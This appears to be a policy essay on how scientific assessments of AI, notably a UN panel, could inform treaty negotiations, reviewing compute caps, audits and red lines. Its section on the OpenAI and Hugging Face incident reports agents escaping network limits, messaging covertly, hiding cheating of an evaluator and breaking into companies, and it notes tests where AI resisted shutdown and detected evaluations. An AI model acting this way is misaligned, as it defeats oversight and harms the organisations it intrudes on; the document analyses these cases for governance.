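| Role of governments | Nominate authors and approve every line of the summary | Nominate candidates and vote on the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Who controls the final text | Governments and authors together | The 40 members | The chair and writers |
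| Subject | Climate change | Benefits, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Usual interval | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year, with some updates |

The UN panel would be most useful for starting a negotiation. Developing countries helped create it and have members on it, so they are less likely to see its findings as an excuse for rich countries to keep AI to themselves. Any state can quote its reports in the General Assembly, which might issue a mandate for treaty talks. If a company disputed the danger, a small country without its own experts could cite the panel's findings.

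The safety report would be more useful once governments were discussing particular risks, because it can cover them in more depth. People who draft treaties already use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) opens its case for a treaty with the report's warning that some experts think a loss of control could lead to human extinction. The paper predates the UN panel.

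Neither the UN panel nor the safety report is well suited to the hardest technical questions in a negotiation between rivals, such as whether one country could detect a large training run in another. Answering them might require new experiments, secret information about computer chips and data centres, and some knowledge of military programmes. The UN panel is only allowed to review existing research on non-military AI. The safety report also summarises the work of others, and governments would hesitate to give secrets to its 100 experts.

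The best argument for a much smaller body is that each side would trust its own experts. The United States, China and perhaps a few countries essential to making advanced chips could each appoint specialists to work on one or two agreed questions, and each side's specialists could watch the other's do the tests. The seismologists who designed the test ban's monitoring system worked in a similar way, although their group was open to more countries. A small group could also start without a vote in the General Assembly, which might suit an American government that objects to the UN's role.

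Findings from a panel of only the two leading AI powers would carry less weight with other countries, which would have reason to suspect that the two had chosen facts that protected their lead. A treaty would eventually need many of those countries, if only to stop companies from moving their most dangerous work to places without rules. The 1958 conference on nuclear tests also showed that experts from rival states can agree too quickly on thin evidence.

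The smaller group could reduce this suspicion by publishing its methods and as many of its results as secrecy allowed. The UN panel could then review the published work on civilian AI and explain it to governments that had no part in the tests. The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, so this would not need a new mandate.

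## What the UN panel has found so far, and what evidence it lacks

The UN panel has published two assessments, a July 2026 report on AI as a whole and a September brief on a single incident. The July report is 58 pages long and cites 386 sources, so a delegate could find support in it for almost any position. Only some of its findings would hold up well if a rival delegation attacked them.

Unlike the IPCC, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not give a confidence level for each finding, but its wording roughly indicates how confident it is. The panel states some findings as measured facts and describes others only as things that "may" or "could" happen. On several questions, it reports studies that contradict each other.

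### Findings with numbers behind them

The panel is most confident about how quickly AI is improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI models, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent, and on the mathematics test FrontierMath, from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel took these figures from the company Scale AI and the research group Epoch AI. It warns that models may have memorised published answers, and that many tests are now too easy to distinguish between very capable models.

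Some of this is already out of date. The panel cited AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, as a surprising milestone in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

Negotiators will probably hear most about the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates this length for software tasks, measured by how long human experts need to do them. The panel reports that it has been doubling every four to seven months. In METR's data, it doubled about every 6.6 months at first and has doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024.

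If AI systems can handle one-hour tasks today, in a year they would handle tasks of about three hours with a doubling time of seven months, and eight hours with a doubling time of four months. The climate convention took 39 months to get from a mandate to entry into force. Over 39 months, task length would grow about 48-fold at the slower rate and about 860-fold at the faster one. The trend may not last that long, and it covers only certain software tasks. But if negotiators wrote a rule around the systems of their first session, those systems would probably be obsolete by the time the treaty took effect.

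The panel is just as definite about who builds advanced AI. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Pilz and colleagues. They are based on where the machines are, which is not always where their owners or users are, and they leave out any machines that a government or company has kept secret.

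American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford University's AI Index. China's share of the notable models was about a third, much larger than its share of the known computing power. Private companies built 91 percent of notable models. At several stages of the supply chain, one company has at least 80 percent of the world market. Examples are ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips and Nvidia in chip design.

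Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and wider access to AI tools does not change this. The tools also work less well for many of their people. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A government without its own experts could not check whether the other parties to an AI treaty were complying.

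Delegates should still check the panel's numbers before quoting them. The summary says that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the underlying chapter puts the share at roughly 60 percent, compares 2018 with 1940, and covers only American workers. The panel also writes that AI developers reportedly generate 75 percent of their new code with AI, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive. It describes a 1,000 percent rise in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, but its own figures (from between 20 and 30 to 423) imply a rise of at least 1,300 percent. None of these errors affects a main finding, but a small error about glaciers was enough to embarrass the IPCC.

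### Catastrophe as a possibility

The panel is more tentative about the worst outcomes. It says that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Advanced systems may allow novices to misuse biotechnology or attack computer networks, and the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could help authoritarian rulers. Bengio said in a statement quoted by Xinhua that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

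Governments can infer little about the size of the danger from the lack of a guarantee. Bengio's sentence would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in three or one in ten thousand. The July report gives no probability, but in the earlier example of two states in a race, restraint could make sense only if the probability of disaster was above 0.1.

The panel has firmer evidence about some of the ways people could lose control of AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. This makes the tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may behave worse in use. The panel concludes that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, and that reliable methods for keeping control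 of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

That conclusion could be more useful to negotiators than a warning about catastrophe. Governments that disagree about the probability of disaster could still agree that nobody can yet show a highly autonomous system will stay under control. They could then ask developers to show this control before using such a system, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe.

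The panel comes close to endorsing an international agreement in its chapter on security. It says rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could reduce risks by avoiding a race to the bottom between companies and countries. This supports cooperation in general but not necessarily a treaty, since shared standards could be voluntary. The panel also does not say which standards would work.

### Where the studies disagree

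The panel reports the most contradictory findings in its chapter on the economy. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel thinks the two countries' different institutions may explain the contrast.

Forecasts of growth differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, whose median forecast was productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year by 2030. Respondents disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about whether AI would advance.

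These forecasts affect a treaty because they estimate what a country would give up by holding back. In the two-state example, a gain of 10 from racing alone put the dividing line at 0.1. If the gain could be anything from 1 to 50, the line could fall anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. A government could then accept everything the panel says about danger and still not know whether restraint was in its interest.

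The panel also describes the benefits and risks of models that anyone can download. Developing countries can adapt these models to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off their access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the model nor recall it. The panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none". More research would not settle whether to limit these models, because countries that rely on them have more to lose from limits than countries with their own closed models.

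In almost all these cases the panel describes disagreements between studies or outside experts. It does not say whether its own members were divided over catastrophic risk.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The panel's report, published on 1 July, relied mainly on laboratory tests for evidence of AI systems defying their safety instructions. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The panel made the incident the subject of its first brief, published on 21 September.

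The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how AI agents got around limits on their network access while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Agents in different test runs also found ways to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate the runs from each other. They tried to cover up having cheated an evaluator, and they broke into some of the systems at OpenAI and at a second company. No human directed the individual steps.

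The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from Anthropic had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September.

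The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

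The members thought the immediate lesson of the incident was that basic cybersecurity had failed. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. They also concluded that stopping this incident did not prove that people could stop a more capable system.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It described how people manage risk in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but did not recommend any policy. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), makes a stronger claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one incident with limited damage, even with other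 research behind it.

Oweke pointed out that briefs also go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel labelled this one an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates while keeping earlier versions available. That is an honest way to publish quickly, but a delegate may quote a sentence that the panel later changes. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was less careful when he said in a United Nations press release that the realities described in the July report were "independently verified". The panel had reviewed existing research, which is different from checking it independently.

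### Whether the agents or the company failed

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel misread the incident. In their view, the system worked as its makers built it. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the panel should have focused on the company's security, oversight and legal liability. They also object to sentences that attribute human motives to the agents, such as one saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group.

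In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the July report. In that report, the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, although it wrote elsewhere that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. A treaty would have to impose duties on governments, and through them on companies, so negotiators would need to describe the role of the people who design and train AI more fully than the panel did.

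Carelessness at the company and a flawed training method could both have contributed to the incident, but they call for different responses. If carelessness was the main cause, each country could deal with its own companies through security rules and liability law. If ordinary training methods give agents unintended goals, every developer using those methods has the problem. A country with strict rules would still be exposed to agents from a country with lax ones, which is a much stronger reason for a treaty. The incidents at Anthropic make a common cause more likely, although the two companies could have been careless in the same way.

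Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misbehaviour is already reason enough to act, even without considering disputed catastrophic risks. In its brief, the panel recognises liability as one way to make companies pay for unsafe work. It adds that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care in cases involving advanced AI, and that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company responsible.

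The panel's most useful points for negotiators are that AI failures can cross national boundaries and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Australia has since had a clear example of a cross-border failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The direct effects were minor, but the harm came from one country and fell on another, unlike most of the damage in the forest surveys.

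### Gaps the panel lists, and two it leaves out

The panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Two are economic: whether gains on individual tasks add up to growth, and how AI affects jobs. The other five are private groups' misuse of chemical and biological technology, AI's environmental harms, its global supply chain, its effects on individuals and societies, and how well existing rules work.

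The biggest gap for negotiators is probably the lack of evidence on which rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include any measurement of real-world effects. Some include no measurement at all, and others track only inputs, such as money or training. Treaty drafters would therefore have few tested rules to copy.

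The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This finding is a weak basis for burdensome limits on AI models, but it could justify lighter measures, such as better testing of what a novice can do with a model's help.

The list does not include loss of control, although the panel elsewhere describes the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem. It also leaves out whether one country could detect a large training run in another, which any limit on training would depend on. The panel uses "AI verification" to mean checking that an AI system works as intended, not the checks between governments that a treaty needs.

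### What the military exclusion removes

Negotiators explicitly limited the panel to non-military AI in the third draft of the resolution that created it, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This limit affects several of the panel's subjects. For example, the panel can study whether AI would help a private group make a dangerous pathogen, but it treats military use of the same technology as outside its mandate.

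The boundary is awkward in computer security. The July report describes an AI model finding a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws, the success rate rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. The panel can explain how criminals or defenders might use these abilities, but it cannot assess their value to armies, which may be willing to pay the most for them.

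The exclusion of military AI therefore removes much of the evidence about why states race. A government deciding whether to hold back will want to know what military advantage it would give up and how far its rivals have got, but the panel can report only on civilian AI. Two governments could agree with all the panel's findings and still refuse to negotiate because each feared the other's military programme.

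It also limits what the panel could contribute to a monitoring system. A civilian data centre can train a military model, and inspectors who saw only the centre's computing power could not tell whether it was doing so.

### Evidence that stays inside companies

The panel warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Leading companies have begun to hold back models they consider too risky, but each sets its own threshold and no outside body checks it. Researchers have some promising methods for looking for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal workings, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access.

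An assessment from November 2026 shows that even an outside investigation may not solve this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used internal company data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It found that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

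In July the panel wrote only that some forecasters expected that using AI to build new AI would speed up progress. METR's later estimate suggests that it has already done so at one leading company, and negotiators would want to know whether the same is true at the others.

However, readers of METR's assessment cannot judge the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. Details that could convince a Chinese official that the AI race was speeding up might also help Chinese companies compete in it. Without those details, the official has to trust an American evaluator's interpretation of confidential evidence from an American company. The UN panel would be in much the same position if it reviewed the assessment.

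METR's access was still valuable. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and a panel that relied on that report would have repeated the mistake.

Delays in publication can hide evidence, just as redaction can. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, before the panel's July report came out. Governments also withhold evidence. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but would not release it publicly.

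### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that governments face an evidence dilemma, because clear proof may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The panel calls this a crucial challenge on the web page for its July report, and considers it serious but not insurmountable in the report itself.

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to wait for clear evidence. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and would prevent a disaster that costs 100, and experts see a 20 percent chance that the disaster is coming. A government that acts now pays 5 whatever happens. If it waits, it pays for the safeguard only if the danger turns out to be real, but it loses 100 if the evidence arrives too late.

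Let r be the chance that the evidence of a real danger comes too late. The average loss from waiting is then 0.2 × (5 × (1 − r) + 100 × r), which equals 1 + 19r. This is less than 5 only if r is below about 21 percent. If the chance of disaster were 50 percent instead of 20 percent, waiting would make sense only if r were below about 5 percent. If it were 10 percent, r could be as high as about 47 percent.

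Governments could therefore get evidence sooner, which lowers r, or act on experts' stated probabilities before the evidence is clear.

The panel's thematic briefs are meant to provide evidence sooner. The first came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, much sooner than an annual report could have. But the agents' activity had begun in May, and the panel had to wait for the companies to disclose it and for METR to investigate. Writing faster might have saved a few weeks, but the panel could not have covered the Australian breach in June, when even the Australian government did not know about it. Briefs could come out much sooner only if companies had to report serious incidents promptly, as providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to.

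Working quickly also makes mistakes more likely, as the 1958 conference on nuclear tests showed. Governments can use a brief as a warning that something has gone wrong, but would be unwise to write its figures into a treaty before other scientists have checked them.

The panel has not given probabilities for the worst outcomes, although such estimates would help governments act before the evidence is complete. According to the September brief, some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and "[n]o reliable estimate" exists. The panel was less strict about economics, where it quoted the median of a survey of forecasts. Economists can check a growth forecast against the results in 2030, but no one has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, so a survey about them might make guesses look more precise than they are.

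Experts could instead forecast smaller events that people can check. The Institute for Security and Technology has drawn up a scale of warning levels, from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms for controlling AI. The panel could ask experts how likely an incident is to reach a certain level within a year, publish their answers and later show whose forecasts were accurate. Governments would gradually learn which experts to trust on the larger question.

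Even honest forecasts may cover too wide a range. If experts put the chance of disaster anywhere from 2 to 40 percent, a government that wants to race can quote the lowest figure and one that wants limits can quote the highest. This disagreement matters less when a measure costs little. If the safeguard in the calculation cost 1 instead of 5, a government that put the chance of disaster at only 10 percent should still act now unless r was below about 9 percent.

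Governments could therefore agree to report incidents or give outside testers more access even if they disagree about how large the danger is. Both measures would also produce some of the evidence the panel lacks. Stopping companies from building more capable systems would be a far greater sacrifice, and a government that doubted the danger would not accept it on the basis of the panel's findings so far.

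## Proposed AI treaties and the facts each depends on

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several AI treaties, each resting on claims that a government would have to accept before it signed. Some concern facts, such as whether safety tests work. Others are judgments about how much risk to run, which no scientific panel can make for a government.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

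The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must assess risks, give people a way to seek redress, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the same duties or choose its own measures to achieve the same goal.

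The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. It leaves out national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. In most cases, the convention would not apply to a company training a dangerous model that it had not released.

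Critics objected most to the loose rules for private companies, which build nearly all advanced models. Negotiators accepted those rules so that countries with very different legal systems, including the United States, could sign. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed too, but China took no part in the talks. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it.

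To join the treaty, a government only has to accept that AI can violate rights the government already protects, and there is plenty of evidence for that. It doesn't have to believe anything controversial about future AI.

### A cap on computation

More ambitious drafts would stop companies from building certain systems. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the drafters needed something they could measure in advance. Most chose the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

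*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out an early proposal for an AI treaty. States would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all fields), however little computation these systems needed.

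States would mainly enforce the treaty themselves. Governments would declare the locations of large numbers of advanced chips, rehearse how to halt a training run in an emergency, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so either could block action against itself. The parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith on creating an agency to verify compliance. That agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could itself build the banned systems safely.

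A state that signed Miotti's proposed treaty would be accepting the preamble's claim that AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear war or an uncontrolled pandemic. It would also have to believe that computation is a fair guide to danger and that 10²⁴ FLOP is roughly the right cap. Better algorithms could make any fixed cap obsolete, so Miotti proposed a yearly conference in Geneva to review the cap and lower it.

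The 2023 draft is now mainly of historical interest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published many of them for anyone to download. A state that adopted the draft today would have to outlaw software that people already have on their own machines.

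### The dispute over compute thresholds

Other drafters and lawmakers have chosen very different numbers. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals by Tolga Bilge, who drafted a treaty in 2023; Robert Trager and other governance researchers; and the campaign group PauseAI. The table compares these with the two drafts above and two domestic rules.

| Proposal or rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
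|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ | Regulation, then a ban |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, then a ban |
| Bilge, 2023 | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Development only in a joint international laboratory, then a ban |
| Trager and others, 2023 | 10²⁴ | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
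| US executive order, 2023 (since revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from the rules' different purposes, since a government needs far less evidence of danger to ask for a report than to impose a ban. But treaty drafters generally chose lower thresholds than lawmakers did, even though the drafters wanted harsher rules.

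The case for counting computation is largely practical. Advanced chips are expensive and few companies make them, so governments can find them, measure them and deny access to them. More computation also tends to produce more capable models, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend computation thresholds as an "initial filter" to pick out models worth examining, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model above the threshold is dangerous.

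Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and critic of compute thresholds, points out that scaling laws are patterns observed so far, not laws of nature. Experts also disagree about which computation a threshold should count. A developer can improve a finished model by training it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold that counts only the first training run misses both.

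Progress in algorithms is a more basic problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues reported. Over three years, that is a factor of 27. At that rate, if states had adopted a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023, a developer could now stay under it and match a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, which is about what outside researchers think the original GPT-4 needed.

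Under Miotti's yearly review, the cap could become up to three times too high before each meeting. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds every couple of months, which would reduce the error to about 20 percent. But progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

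Computation remains popular largely because nobody has found a better measure that can be used before a model exists. The number of a model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, rises with computation but is harder to monitor. Researchers have no standard way to measure the quality of training data. Governments' real concern is a model's dangerous abilities, but developers can test for these only once the model exists.

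Scientists could settle part of this dispute by measuring how quickly algorithms improve and how well computation predicts the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Governments would still have to decide how much danger justifies a ban.

### Audits with the power to pause

In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would use a compute threshold only to decide which models need close inspection. They did not propose a specific threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and several other countries, would set and revise it.

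Developers above the threshold would have to let these institutes examine their models, including the inner workings, during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and its attitude to safety. Cloud computing companies would report how much computation their customers used. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and its drafters think it would work only if both the United States and China joined.

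A government could sign this treaty without believing that catastrophe is likely, as long as it thought the risk was worth checking. But it would have to trust the tests, including those of other countries. An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the parties would have to recognise each other's results. China and the United States, for example, would each rely on the other's institute to determine whether the other's models were safe.

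The main objection is that the science of testing is not ready. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Since then, the UN panel has reported that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so even a failed test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

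Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests alone are not enough, so they would add the audits of security and management and let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks stay below a set limit. Nuclear regulators in the United States use such limits, including a goal that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to its core. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that goal, but setting it required a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has made the equivalent decision for AI.

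The treaty's effect would also depend on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene, and wants tests designed to provide it. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their systems are safe. If the tests are inconclusive, as they often are, training continues under the first rule and stops under the second. Unless the treaty specified which rule applied, two governments could read the same test results and disagree about what it required.

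### A halt before superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that goes much further. It would stop progress towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The institute, an American organisation, has long warned that such AI could kill everyone.

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and hope to bring in nearly every other state. Both would be first members of its executive council, and each could veto any decision. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers had used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. Companies could keep running existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

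Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. To make secret training difficult, the parties would also move all large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. An unmonitored group could be no larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, such a group would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

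Limits on computation would not be enough if algorithms kept improving, so the draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The coalition could use export controls and economic sanctions against states that broke the rules or did not join, and could eventually use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

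Before signing, a government would have to accept several claims:

- Superintelligence could come soon and might well cause human extinction.
- Developers will not learn to control it in time.
- Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.
- Inspectors can find nearly all the world's advanced chips.

For the first claim, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on expert opinion. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. The UN panel has since concluded that no reliable estimate exists.

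The argument does not depend on a precise figure, though, because the loss would be so large. In the earlier example of two states, the loss from a disaster was 100 and the dividing line was 10 percent. If the loss were 1,000, the line would be 1 percent. A government that accepted the description of the danger could think the disaster quite unlikely and still want the treaty.

Many readers will object that this plan is too extreme for an unproven danger. Scher and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry and others already take strict precautions against much less likely and less deadly accidents. They admit that their plan would give up useful technology, end the United States' lead, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They think a race would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that the political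 will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages.

Delay may have weakened the plan. According to the plan, it would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but once AI could do much of the work of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people ran existing models. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which suggests that this point may be close.

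Some proposals would have states sign a treaty while the science was unsettled and treat later agreement among scientists as a reason to lift its restrictions. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, to last at least until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest lifting the restrictions in their proposed agreement when researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work.

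### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took a simpler approach in September 2025. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Both of the UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, signed it. A government that opposes a treaty could use their signatures to question the panel's neutrality.

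The call contains no treaty text or numerical thresholds, and its organisers do not endorse any particular list. They offer examples of possible red lines:

- letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons
- using AI for mass surveillance
- deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction
- building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
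- building systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them

To enforce the lines, governments would write them into national law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An independent international body would check compliance.

Some of these lines hardly depend on science. The United States and China did not need to know how capable AI would become to agree in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A ban on systems that can copy themselves depends on it more, because someone has to test for that ability and decide how much of it the ban allows. Self-improvement would be even harder to define. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, with their managers' approval, and would argue that they had authorised every step.

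An earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, would put the burden of proof on developers. Under the statement, which came out of a 2024 meeting in Beijing, developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. They could do so with thorough tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

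An obvious criticism of the red lines call is that people can agree on it only because it leaves the lines vague. The organisers answer that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. They report that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but it is much harder to agree on a specific limit, such as how capable a model may be at cyberattacks, than on areas of concern.

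Governments are going to miss the deadline, because in early December 2026 they have no agreement on red lines, let alone one with working enforcement. The organisers' own timetable was more modest than their public demand. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. They also suggested that the UN panel write a brief on red lines and that the Geneva meeting in July define a set of them. The panel wrote its first brief about the Hugging Face incident instead, and the Geneva meeting ended with a non-binding summary.

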